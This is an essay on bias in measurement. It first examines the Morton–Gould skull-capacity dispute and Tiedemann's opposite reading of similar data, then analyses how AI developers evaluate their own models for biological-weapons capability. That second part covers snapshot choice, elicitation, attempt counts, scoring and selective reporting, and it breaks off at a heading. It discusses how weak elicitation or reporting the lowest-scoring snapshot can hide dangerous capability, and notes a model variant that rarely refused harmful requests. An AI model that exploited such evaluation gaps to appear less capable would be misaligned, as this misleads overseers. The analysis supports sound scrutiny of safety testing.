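Gould also accused Morton of adjusting the sample itself. The Native American average had "plummeted" to 79, he wrote, because Peruvians had grown from 23% of the skulls to nearly half. Lewis and colleagues answer that Morton's 1849 average gave the Peruvians a third of the weight however many there were, and that the average fell by only 0.3 cubic inches. (They start from 79.6 here. From the 80.2 they give elsewhere, the fall would be 0.9.)

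Their answer rebuts the charge about the plummeting average but does not fully rebut the one about the Peruvian skulls. Peruvian skulls had 23% of the weight in the straight mean of 1839, and more once Morton averaged three subgroups instead. Had their weight stayed at 23%, the 1849 average would have been between 81 and 82. Still, a straight mean of the 1849 skulls is 79.5, almost the same as Morton's figure, and there is no sign that he looked for the averaging method that gave the lowest result.

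### Subgroups, sex and a misprint

Morton did report averages for Native American peoples, contrary to one of Gould's most repeated charges. Gould accused him of selective reporting, writing that he often gave averages for branches of the "Caucasian" race but never for Native American peoples, so that the large Iroquois skulls "remained hidden in his raw data". Lewis and colleagues found at least twelve Native American averages in *Crania Americana*, including one for the Iroquois, which Morton described as "within two inches of the Caucasian mean".

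The complaint fits the 1849 table better. That table lists five English skulls on one line and seven Anglo-American skulls on another, but combines 161 skulls from the Iroquois, Lenape, Cherokee, Shoshone and many other peoples on a single line, "Barbarous Tribes". Readers could still calculate the separate averages themselves from the *Catalogue*.

Gould also faulted Morton for ignoring sex. The mix of men and women can change an average. The first 51 entries that Morton printed in 1849 include seven adult Hindu skulls: three men at 78, 85 and 90 cubic inches, and four women at 67 to 74. Lewis and colleagues accept that equal numbers of each sex would have given better averages. They deny that Morton could have used sex to favour one race, since other people collected the skulls, nothing suggests he excluded any by sex, and he could not reliably tell a man's skull from a woman's. He probably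 judged sex largely by size, in which case skulls labelled male were bound to be bigger.

Weisberg counts sex as a point in Gould's favour and adds that Morton's "Negroid" males had larger skulls than his "Caucasian" males. But if Morton judged sex by size, this comparison is suspect too. Gould also noted that the Peruvians were short. Brain size does vary with body size, but Kaplan and colleagues point out that Morton could not have been expected to know this. Leaving out sex and stature made his averages less informative, but it does not show prejudice.

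The misprint is the weakest of the charges. Gould thought Morton didn't check the printed 82 for Native Americans, which should have been 80, because the figure pleased him too much. But the correct figure appears on the page before the table in *Crania Americana*, and Lewis and colleagues found Morton's correction repeated, in old ink, in Gould's copy of the book. The error also did not change the ranking, since Native Americans came between "Caucasians" and "Ethiopians" with either figure.

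### Gould's errors and his defenders

From his recalculated 1849 averages, Gould concluded that there were "no differences to speak of" among Morton's races. The averages all fell between 83 and 86 cubic inches, with "Caucasians" at 85. That figure was also wrong, and Lewis and colleagues, citing Gould's later book, correct it to 87. Gould's errors mostly raised the Native American average, and one lowered the "Caucasian" average, which helped produce the equality he reported. Lewis and colleagues conclude that Gould's analysis is probably a stronger example of bias than Morton's.

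Weisberg and Paul call that accusation undeserved, but they address only the change from seed to shot and leave the averages to others. Weisberg had earlier defended most of Gould's arguments while granting that Gould made some errors and overstated his case. Two of the claims Weisberg lists as mistaken are that the races did not differ at all in cranial capacity and that Native Americans had the largest skulls in the collection.

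With both corrections, Gould's range of 83 to 86 becomes roughly 83 to 87, which is still far narrower than Morton's 79 to 92. His overall point that the printed ranking exaggerated the differences therefore holds, although he was wrong to claim that he had found the proper averages. In the passage quoted in *The "Gould versus Morton" Debate*, he wrote that "prior prejudice may be found anywhere", even in the adding of sums, and his own errors suggest that this applied to him too.

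### Skulls that cannot answer the question

Kaplan and colleagues think Gould and his critics were both looking for a correct way to average Morton's skulls when none exists, because the skulls were never a sample from defined populations. They compare the problem to finding the average height of a genus of trees with two species, one common and one rare. Someone interested in the trees now standing should count every tree equally, while someone interested in how the species differ should count each species equally. Even with every tree measured, neither method is better until one knows what the average is for.

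Morton's case is worse, because nobody can say which people his averages describe. He left out children under 16, "idiots" and people of mixed race, but kept the Fellahs, although he considered them a blend of Egyptians and Arabs. Kaplan and colleagues ask whether an average "Indian" should include someone with one European grandparent, and whether it should describe the population of the Americas before or after disease and killing destroyed much of it. Morton's races were not biological units either, since he put Australians and Africans in one group.

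Morton also had to take the skulls that people could get for him. He tried to fill gaps and listed what the collection lacked, but his sources were burial sites, cemeteries and correspondents. The "Native Irish" average of 87 is based on six skulls. According to Morton's entries, the largest belonged to a man of 21 who had been in prison for larceny, and the smallest to a woman of about 40 from an abbey in County Cork. One of his Chinese skulls came from a man executed for murder. No calculation can make such a collection representative of Ireland or China. *How "Caucasoids" got such big crania and why they shrank* likewise attributes Morton's ranking to sampling error, along with his acceptance of the hierarchical thinking of his time.

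Correspondents occasionally sent Morton European or African skulls labelled as "Indian", and he was confident that "a practised eye" could separate them without difficulty. His expectations could therefore have influenced which skulls he counted in each group, and remeasuring the skulls cannot detect this. If he moved untypical skulls out of a group, the group would look more uniform than it was. He judged by shape, so the effect on capacity may have been small, but nobody knows how many skulls he reassigned.

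These decisions matter more because skulls varied so much within each group. Kaplan and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 44 times as much of the variance in Morton's readings as differences between his races. The group averages are so close that adding or dropping a few skulls can change their order. Kaplan and colleagues think the grouped mean is only an average of averages that meant little to begin with, because Morton's peoples were neither independent of one another nor equal in size, and most of his samples were tiny.

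They are right that the collection cannot show how large the heads of any race were, but we can still use it to test Morton for bias by checking whether he treated like cases alike. This check does not require a correct average to compare his with. He treated like cases alike with the Native American peoples in *Crania Americana*, whose averages he reported freely, but not with the Hindus and the Peruvians.

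The same check applies to anyone who reanalyses the data. Gould had all the measurements when he chose a minimum of four skulls, and could easily have seen how a different minimum would change the results. He had as much freedom in his analysis as Morton, and a conclusion of his own to favour. The same was true of his critics. Kaplan and colleagues cite a *Nature* editorial noting that several of the 2011 team had links with the University of Pennsylvania, where the skulls are kept, and an interest in freeing the collection from the stigma of bias. There is no evidence that this affected their calculations, and they published their spreadsheets.

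Gould's own remedy was openness of this kind, but it works slowly. Lewis and colleagues published their list of his omissions 33 years after his article, and teachers assigned his version to students for much of that time. Before calculating anything, Gould could have written down the minimum sample, the list of peoples and a commitment to treat all five races alike. Because the readings were already in print, nobody could have been sure that he had not looked at them first, so he could also have reported the average under every reasonable rule to show readers how far the ranking depended on the choice.

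## How similar numbers led Morton and Tiedemann to opposite conclusions

The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann (1781–1861), who taught at Heidelberg, measured skulls from the same five races as Morton and found no reason to place Africans below Europeans. His first account of the work, *On the Brain of the Negro*, appeared in English in the Royal Society's journal in 1836, three years before Morton published his first averages. Tiedemann's figures resemble Morton's, so the measurements alone cannot explain why the two men disagreed.

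### Tiedemann's 248 skulls

Tiedemann weighed each skull empty, filled the braincase with dry millet seed through the foramen magnum, and weighed it again. He reported the difference, which was the weight of the seed, in apothecaries' ounces, twelve to the pound. He never poured the seed into a measuring vessel, so he avoided one of the two packing steps in Morton's method, though filling a skull loosely would still have made him underestimate its capacity. His skulls belonged to museums, hospitals and private collections in Britain, Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands. He used only those whose origin he trusted, and he named the owner of each so that others could check his work.

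Tiedemann printed the weight of seed for every skull but gave no average for any race. Mitchell later calculated the averages, which the table shows in ounces next to Morton's 1839 averages in cubic inches.

| Race | Skulls | Tiedemann's average | Smallest | Largest | Morton's average, 1839 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 117 | 39.59 | 27.8 | 57.5 | 87 |
| American | 27 | 39.15 | 26.2 | 59.0 | 80 |
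| Malay | 43 | 38.56 | 19.4 | 49.2 | 81 |
| Mongolian | 20 | 38.41 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 83 |
| African | 41 | 37.17 | 25.0 | 54.3 | 78 |

(Mitchell gives 31.8 ounces for the smallest American skull, but Tiedemann's list includes one of 26.2, and the average of 39.15 is right only with that skull in it.)

Both sets of averages rank "Caucasians" first and Africans last, but Native Americans are second in Tiedemann's data and fourth in Morton's. Penn Today's *A new take on the 19th-century skull collection of Samuel Morton* therefore overstates the similarity when it calls the two an almost perfect match. In the larger set of 489 skulls that Tiedemann published in 1837, the African average (37.59) was slightly above the Malay one (37.53). Tiedemann's ounces of millet do not convert neatly into Morton's cubic inches, but percentages can be compared. The African average was 6% below the "Caucasian"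 one in Tiedemann's 1836 data and 10% below it in Morton's 1839 table.

### Averages against ranges

Tiedemann's "Caucasian" average is 2.4 ounces higher than his African average. Within each group, the largest skull held nearly 30 ounces more seed than the smallest, about twelve times that difference. The standard deviation in both groups is between 4.6 and 4.7 ounces, so the averages differ by about half a standard deviation. Of the 41 African skulls, 11 held more than the "Caucasian" average, and 34 of the 117 "Caucasian" skulls held less than the African average. If one skull were picked at random from each group, the "Caucasian" one would be larger about 64 times in 100.

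Tiedemann concluded from these overlapping ranges that the African braincase "in general, is not smaller". Morton also printed the largest and smallest reading for each group, but ranked the groups by their averages. Mitchell points out that neither man gave a reason for his choice.

An average can show which group has larger skulls overall, while the spread shows how little we can tell about a person's skull from their group. Anyone deciding whether the law may treat every African as inferior to every European needs to know the spread, because such a law applies to individuals. To that extent, Tiedemann chose the more relevant statistic.

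But a range depends on only two skulls, so a single unusual one can change it a lot. The top of Tiedemann's African range is one skull that held 54.3 ounces. It came from an Ibo man who died in Sierra Leone, and Dr Knox of Edinburgh owned it. The next largest African skull held 43.9 ounces, and about twenty "Caucasian" skulls held more than that. Without the Ibo man's skull, the ranges would have looked much less alike. Ranges can also overlap when the averages differ. If Tiedemann's skulls had been random samples, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.4 ounces between the averages less than one time in a hundred.

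His grouping matters as well. The title of the paper announces a comparison with Europeans, yet the "Caucasian" group included 24 men from Asia, whose skulls averaged 36.1 ounces. The 38 African men averaged 37.8 and the 77 European men 41.3. So the African men had larger skulls than one part of the "Caucasian" race and smaller skulls than another, and the shortfall against European men was about 8.5%, not far from Morton's 10%. Tiedemann remarked on the small skulls of the Hindus but did not ask how they affected his comparison. His statement that the African brain was "quite as large" as the European one is therefore hard to defend from his own list. (Four of the African skulls came from children or young people, which lowers their average a little.)

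Tiedemann did use averages when he compared the sexes. He wrote that women's brains weighed on average four to eight ounces less than men's, and pointed out that women's bodies were lighter too. If he had treated race the same way, he would have had to report a difference and then look for an explanation. Later writers calculated racial averages from his data. According to Mitchell, some used them to attack his conclusion, as Andrew Combe did in 1838, and others to support it, as John Bachman did in 1850.

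### Tiedemann's own convictions

Tiedemann had reason to hope for the result he reported. At the start of his paper, he wrote that if Africans really were inferior, they would occupy a different place in society from the one Britain had recently given them. Britain had passed its act abolishing slavery in 1833. At the end, he praised Britain for ending the slave trade and cited Haiti and Sierra Leone as evidence that free Black people could live under mild laws without whips or chains.

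The historian Robert Richards, in *The beautiful skulls of Schiller and the Georgian girl* (2018), describes Tiedemann as a liberal who used skull measurements to argue scientifically against slavery. Tiedemann had studied with Blumenbach, who taught that all humans were one species, and had probably known some of the Black families in Cassel, where his father was a professor. He warned other scientists against becoming attached to a "favourite theory".

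Tiedemann did not always follow his own advice in the paper. He fairly objected to hostile accounts of Africans because the writers had mostly observed enslaved people in the colonies, but he relied on favourable accounts from travellers he called credible. He also showed racial prejudice, describing some coastal peoples as "ugly and degenerate", with bones that resembled an ape's in certain respects.

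To his credit, Tiedemann said what evidence would have counted against his conclusion. He asked whether African and European brains differed in any essential way and whether the African brain was more like an orangutan's, and wrote that if the answers were yes, there would be reason to accept African inferiority. But he didn't say how large a difference would be essential, which left him plenty of room for judgement.

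He also offered more direct evidence about mental ability than the weight of seed a skull could hold. His examples included Anton Wilhelm Amo, who took a doctorate in philosophy at Wittenberg, James Derham, a physician in New Orleans, and the poet Phillis Wheatley. These examples refute the claim that Africans were incapable of learning, though they cannot establish the average ability of a population.

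Tiedemann believed that there was "undoubtedly a very close connexion" between the absolute size of a brain and its owner's intellect, so it mattered a great deal that he did not rank the averages. He was right about equality, but his argument for it from brain size was weak, because a reader who preferred averages could have used the same premise and data to argue for Morton's ranking.

### From skull volume to separate origins

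Morton never set out his whole argument in one place. Pieced together from his books and the 1849 table, it has four steps:

*skull volume → brain size → mental ability → fixed racial difference → separate origins*

The step from skull volume to brain size is the soundest, because a larger braincase generally means a larger brain. Morton treated the skull's capacity and the "bulk of the brain" as the same quantity, although the braincase also holds membranes, blood and fluid.

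The step from brain size to mental ability is much weaker. Tiedemann's evidence for it came from extreme cases. The brain of the naturalist Georges Cuvier weighed about 59.5 ounces and that of the surgeon Guillaume Dupuytren 58, while European men in general ranged from 38 to 54. The brains of two men with severe intellectual disabilities weighed 20.5 and 23.5 ounces. But a disorder that stunts the brain can damage the mind even if ordinary differences in size have no effect on ability, and two celebrated Frenchmen are a hand-picked sample. Tiedemann's table of skulls also contains a small counterexample. One of the two Dutchmen he labelled as talented had a skull measurement of 39.25 ounces, below the average for European men.

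A difference between two groups of skulls may also reflect only a difference in body size. Mitchell told Penn Today that the lack of body-size data may be the biggest fault in Morton's research, and that heads from around the world cannot be meaningfully compared without such data. Most of Morton's skulls reached him without any record of the body, so he could not have corrected for body size even if he had thought of it.

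The right correction is also not obvious. Tiedemann found that the brain made up between 1/22 and 1/27 of body weight in many lean people, but between 1/50 and 1/100 in stout ones. If that ratio measured intelligence, people would become less intelligent as they gained weight. He also noted that some small birds have larger brains for their size than humans do. Correcting for body size would therefore remove one false explanation of the differences between groups, but the remaining differences would still not measure intelligence.

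To show that the differences he measured were fixed, Morton needed evidence from more than one period, and he had some. In his 1849 table, the 55 ancient Egyptian skulls average 80 cubic inches, as do the 17 skulls of Fellahs from his own time. The 62 native African skulls average 83, and the 12 skulls of American-born Black people average 82. These figures are consistent with fixed skull sizes. But the Egyptians had stayed in Egypt, where the same climate and food might have kept their skulls the same size, and a few generations under slavery in America are a poor test of how much a different environment can change skull size. Even if average skull sizes did stay the same for centuries, any difference in ability might not have.

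The last step, concluding that the races had separate origins, hardly depends on the measurements. Races could have had equal or unequal brains whether they were created separately or descended from one population. Blumenbach, as Richards explains, thought that climate, food and habits had turned one original stock into five varieties that shaded into one another. Richards divides the craniologists of the period into those who thought racial features were permanent and those who thought they could change, but both groups measured skulls in much the same way.

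Morton reached his view of racial origins before he presented any measurements. On the third page of the essay that opens *Crania Americana*, he stated his belief that each race was suited to its region from the start, reasoning that God would hardly have left Noah's descendants to struggle against unfamiliar climates with uncertain means. Theories of Race concludes that Morton read his skull statistics as information about how God had fitted people to their stations in life. If so, separate creation was a premise of his work on skulls, although he later wrote as if the research had supported it.

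### What Morton would have counted as contrary evidence

In 1849 Morton wrote that he had always favoured "primeval diversities among men" and that later investigations had confirmed him in this view. He did not say what result would have changed his mind, though several of the findings he listed might have.

He called Egypt the cradle of the arts and sciences, yet the ancient Egyptians had smaller brains than any other "Caucasian" people except the Hindus. The average African brain was three cubic inches larger than theirs. The "Barbarous tribes" of America had larger brains (84 cubic inches) than the "demi-civilized" Peruvians (75) and Mexicans (79). If brain size determined what a people could achieve, all three results should have been reversed.

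Morton deserves credit for printing these results prominently, in a numbered list, but he drew no conclusion from them. In a footnote to the same paper, he ranked the peoples of the Americas and placed the "Toltecan nations", his name for the family made up of the Peruvians and Mexicans, highest, even though they had the smallest average skulls in his American group. He placed the Fuegians lowest, but wrote in the same paper that he had no Fuegian skulls.

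The footnote bears on the dispute over whether Morton equated skull capacity with intelligence. Lewis and colleagues doubt that he did, and argue that without that belief he had less motive to manipulate the averages. The ranking of the "Toltecans" gives their view some support, because someone who judged peoples strictly by brain size could not have placed the Toltecans first. Mitchell, by contrast, told Penn Today that both Morton and Tiedemann thought a bigger and more complex brain made an individual or species superior.

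Morton's letter to his friend Phillips, printed at the front of *Crania Americana*, falls between these positions. Morton wrote that they had both long accepted that the brain is the organ of the mind and that its parts have different functions, but had been slow to accept phrenologists' detailed claims. He said he would present the facts "unbiassed by theory" and let readers draw their own conclusions. In the next paragraph he described a "singular harmony" between Native Americans' mental character and the shape of their skulls as phrenologists interpreted it. By 1849, in the introduction to his catalogue, reproduced in *The "Gould versus Morton" Debate*, he listed phrenology only as a subordinate purpose of the collection, behind comparing the skulls of different races and of animals.

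Morton probably believed in a loose link between brain size and intellect, which he mentioned when it suited his case and ignored when it didn't. That would explain the harmony he saw in 1839 and his lack of concern about the Egyptians. But if capacity does indicate intelligence, the Egyptians and Peruvians count against his view of the races, and if it doesn't, the large "Teutonic" skulls don't support it.

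This is a failure of construct validity. Morton's shot readings were good evidence of the volume of the skulls in his collection, but measuring more skulls or using better shot would not have made them evidence about intelligence or creation.

### Two readings of the case

In a section headed "Biased Scientists Are Inevitable, Biased Results Are Not", Lewis and colleagues accept that Morton was biased, as all scientists are, but argue that a well-designed method can largely protect the results from the investigator's bias. Mitchell agrees that the measurements were probably unbiased but warns that "unbiased data" are not the same as unbiased science. He argues that the data left room for opposite interpretations and that political and ethical beliefs helped Morton and Tiedemann choose between them.

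Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a result. If the results are the volumes of individual skulls, Lewis and colleagues are right, at least about the measurements made with shot. But most people who read about Morton's results in the 1840s wanted to know about the races, and his method did not guard against bias in his conclusions about them. He had no rule for choosing between an average and a range, for testing whether volume indicated ability, or for deciding when a small-brained civilisation should count as evidence against his view.

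Evidence that Morton had measured his skulls well was easily mistaken for evidence that he had been right about race. Kaplan and colleagues complain that the 2011 paper by Lewis and colleagues, by clearing Morton's measurements so prominently, wrongly implied that his project as a whole was largely sound. They report that members of a white supremacist website welcomed the paper as proof that Gould was a fraud and took it as broad support for their own views, although Lewis and colleagues had used Morton's racial labels only reluctantly.

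Mitchell's comparison shows that similar data did not settle the question, since the two men drew opposite conclusions, but it does not show that prejudice settled it for either of them. Tiedemann and Morton also differed in their training, their religious arguments and whose work they trusted. Morton does not seem to have engaged with Tiedemann's study during his lifetime, since Mitchell finds mentions of it only in Morton's posthumously published papers.

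The stronger evidence of bias comes from Morton's own work. He stated his belief in separate creation before presenting his measurements, and he kept to his ranking of peoples even when his skull measurements contradicted it. In 1849 he also estimated a gap of nine cubic inches without showing his calculation. His convictions therefore most plausibly affected his choice of comparison and his interpretation of the averages. Tiedemann's convictions probably affected his work in the same way when he decided that overlapping ranges meant equal brains. Before seeing the figures, neither man had written down which comparison would settle the question.

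## The choices a developer makes when testing its own model

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 whose topics included whether the model could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two of Anthropic's capability thresholds apply to this risk. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a familiar kind. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the known-weapons threshold because it could not confidently rule that out, and concluded that the model had not reached the novel-weapons threshold.

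To reach a result, Anthropic's staff had to choose the tasks, the version of the model, the elicitation method, the number of attempts, the people to compare the model with, the scoring method and what to publish. Anthropic describes these choices more fully than most developers do, so readers can see where a different choice would have changed the result.

### Tasks that stand in for a weapon

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so testers use substitutes. For known weapons, Anthropic used long planning exercises in virology, a set of virology questions with images, and a genetic design task. For novel weapons, it used harmless material to test how well the model could predict the behaviour of biological sequences and design better ones. Specialists also tried to work out harmful plans with the model's help (red teaming). Small teams of biologists used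 the model to plan a defence against a crop disease.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews eight developers' biology tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought the virology questions were the most informative, because those questions draw on practical know-how that is hard to find online. They had more doubts about LAB-Bench, a broader set. In one part, models look for mistakes that the testers have inserted into published laboratory protocols, but anybody misusing a model could look up the correct protocol.

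Ho and Berg's main finding was that a low score on a question set is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is hard to interpret because the questions leave out manual skill and access to a laboratory. Question sets can therefore rule out danger only while models do badly on them, and models soon stopped doing badly. Ho and Berg agreed with Anthropic that nobody could rule out danger from Claude Opus 4, its strongest model in the spring of 2025, but they did not think the tests had shown it to be dangerous. Trials in a real laboratory would help, but they could also overestimate or underestimate the danger. A trial that supplies the equipment removes an obstacle that a criminal would face, and one that lasts a few weeks may underestimate what somebody could do over several years.

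When a test stops being reassuring, the developer has to decide whether to keep it. Stein-Perlman (2025) gives an example in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Anthropic had written of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its LAB-Bench test was no longer a valid way to rule out danger. Anthropic did not mention this in its report on the Claude 4 models, reporting only that they were below the threshold.

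In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic announced that it would drop the genetic design task because it doubted that a high score meant the designs would work. The model had met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, so Anthropic was giving up one of its more reassuring results. But it already treated the known-weapons threshold as reached, so reassurance on that point was of little use to it.

### Which version of the model

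A model changes throughout its training, and developers save copies, called snapshots, along the way. The finished product also refuses many dangerous requests, which can make it look incapable when it is only unwilling. Anthropic therefore did its red teaming, and part of its automated testing, on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without the training to refuse. (The card's summary of findings has all of these evaluations run on the final snapshot, which contradicts the detailed account two pages later.)

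Testing the helpful-only snapshot solves one problem but may make the finished model look less capable than it is. Anthropic ruled out the novel-weapons threshold mainly because of weaknesses that red teamers reported, such as a lack of original ideas. It suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat worse in the snapshot than in the finished model, which would have pushed the evidence towards a rule-out. Anthropic acknowledges this, adds that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the finished model, and says that the problem modestly lowers its confidence.

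Versions of the same model can differ greatly. After Anthropic announced an earlier model, Mythos Preview, people disagreed about whether it was much better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI pointed out that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one from April. On Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

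Outside testers depend on the developer to give them the right version of the model. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a group that specialises in biological risks, lists what it received from OpenAI and when. It got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. It had updated configurations by 6 November and a final report ready on 13 November, four days before the release. One early variant, with the separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused a set of requests that it should have refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, so a report that identified the model only as "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have given either result.

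### Elicitation and the number of attempts

Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy in October 2024 and listed several lapses. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In its tests of autonomy, Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks the policy specified. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, and it had not designed the tests in one domain to provide the margin for future growth that the policy required.

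Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. The lapses did not all affect the results in the same way. Missing techniques lower a score, but Anthropic's teams spent the three extra days improving elicitation, which tends to raise it, and Anthropic thought the replacement tasks gave a stronger test. Outsiders can discuss these lapses only because the policy had named the tasks and the interval beforehand and Anthropic chose to publish the review.

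The effect of elicitation is clearest when two teams test the same model. Stein-Perlman compares Anthropic's results on some AI research tasks with METR's. Anthropic scored Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24, while METR had scored the older model at 0.51. The two teams' scores for the older model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but did not explain why. Outside researchers also repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman did not think Meta's model was dangerous, but thought Meta's tests gave no grounds for ruling that out.

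The number of attempts can change a verdict by arithmetic alone. Suppose that a model succeeds in 20% of single attempts, that each attempt is independent of the others, and that a company has set its cut-off at 50%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

*1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89*

The model scores far below the cut-off with one attempt and far above it with ten. Four attempts would be enough to cross it (59%).

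The real effect may be smaller, because an average of 20% over many tasks can come about in different ways:

| What lies behind the 20% average | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance on every task | 20% | 89% |
| A 40% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | just under 50% |
| Certain success on a fifth of the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 20% |

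Testers who make only one attempt per task cannot tell these models apart, even though the model in the top row is much closer to being able to do every task.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score allowing the model several attempts and got about 0.72. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI and Anthropic were allowing only one attempt on such tasks in 2025. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten, reasoning that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved easily.

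The right measure depends on whether the person misusing the model could recognise a success. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked and can try again, so at least one success in ten attempts is a sensible measure for cybersecurity. But a beginner who gets ten sets of laboratory instructions may not know which one is sound. The red teaming of Mythos 5.1 supports this distinction, since users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

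### Whom to compare the model with, and how to score it

Anthropic had an unusually good comparison group for one of its sequence-design tests. Its partner Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the task to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The participants had two to three hours. The model had a two-hour limit on tool use, and Anthropic sampled eight attempts. Anthropic set two marks of notable ability for the model's mean score: beating three-quarters of the human participants, and beating the best of them.

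Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark. At predicting how sequences would behave, its mean score was also above the 90th percentile of the human scores, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Its best attempt therefore passed the higher mark for prediction, but its mean did not. Anthropic used the mean, as its stated rule required.

Anthropic also ran a version of the test in which the model got 24 hours instead of two and could read eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, but Anthropic did not compare these results with the human scores, because the people had not had this extra help. That is fair to the human participants, but it means that the marks apply to the test with weaker elicitation. A team with a dangerous project would presumably give the model all the help it could.

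Anthropic handled a change of scoring more carefully than Gould did when he introduced his minimum of four skulls. It found that two newer measures separated recent models better than the old ones, but it reported them only as extra information and kept its thresholds on the old measures for consistency with earlier cards. Even a routine software update can change which model scores higher. After one such update to the virology questions, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and both models scored well above the human expert average of 0.22 with either version.

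The red teamers' ratings raise the same problem with averages as Morton's measurements. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Of the three chemists, two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert (a 3 on the scale) and one gave it 0. If both did give a 3, the chemists' median is 3 and their mean is 2. Anthropic based its summary on the fact that no expert had yet given any model a 4, rather than on either average.

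The crop disease exercise came closest to testing whether a model can replace scarce specialists, which is the question in the novel-weapons threshold. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This is evidence against a rule-out, but it is weak because there were only five teams, all of them had the model, and defending a crop is a different job from making a weapon.

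### From scores to a verdict

Mythos 5.1 passed at least one mark on each of the two automated tests for novel weapons. This had no automatic consequence, because Anthropic regards the tests as necessary but insufficient evidence. Anthropic ruled out that the model had reached the threshold because of four weaknesses it considered disqualifying: the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the scientific literature, and made plans that were too confident or ignored practical limits. Anthropic had already cited the first two when it ruled out the threshold for Mythos 5, and added the other two for Mythos 5.1.

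Each of these weaknesses is a plausible reason to think that a model cannot replace a leading scientist. But if Anthropic can add to the list after seeing the results, a later model might overcome all four and still fall short of the threshold because of a fifth. In an outside review of the public evidence for this verdict, MCNAIR pointed out how much the verdict depended on evaluations carried out by people. Such evaluations probably capture more of the threat than a question set can, but they also leave more room for judgement.

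The same difficulty came up in November with Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two results from that model's card. No team's report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is reassuring. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, a worrying increase from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed with the rule-out for novel weapons and thought Anthropic's decisions mostly good, but called the decisions "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

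### What reaches the reader

Stein-Perlman had made much the same complaint about all three leading developers in 2025. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its model o3, which did very well on one and matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being dangerous, without explaining why they were not already dangerous. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 had done "generally" better than its predecessor on three simulated networks, but did not give the score. None of the three developers said what result would have changed its conclusion.

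Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model was tested for weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon. Ho and Berg accept this but doubt it explains every omission, because developers also left out harmless facts, such as a test's maximum score. Four of the eight developers they looked at (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biology tests.

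The newest cards are better in several ways. The Mythos 5.1 card explains what most of its marks mean, reports repeated attempts on the tests for novel weapons and gives reasons for the verdict, all of which Stein-Perlman had found missing or inadequate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations used to assess each threshold and for "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results mattered. For example, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test that OpenAI labels exploratory, in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. OpenAI (2026) also keeps a dated change log for its GPT-6 Astra card. The September entry records that OpenAI updated some alignment evaluations and put the results of the new versions in an appendix.

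These are improvements in explanation. Because a card comes out after the tests, readers can't tell from its headings whether the developer had already seen the scores when it sorted the evaluations into decisive and informational. Progress has also been uneven. In *GPT 5.5*, from the spring of 2026, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

Selective reporting is hardest to detect when a developer leaves out whole versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, where developers could test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good variants differ only by chance, the best will be about two standard deviations too high on average. A developer that wanted to rule out a dangerous capability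 could instead report the snapshot with the lowest score. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, and Anthropic states that it judges the release candidate together with the trend across earlier snapshots. But a reader who sees only one set of scores cannot check whether the developer chose the lowest.

### What each verdict is worth to a developer

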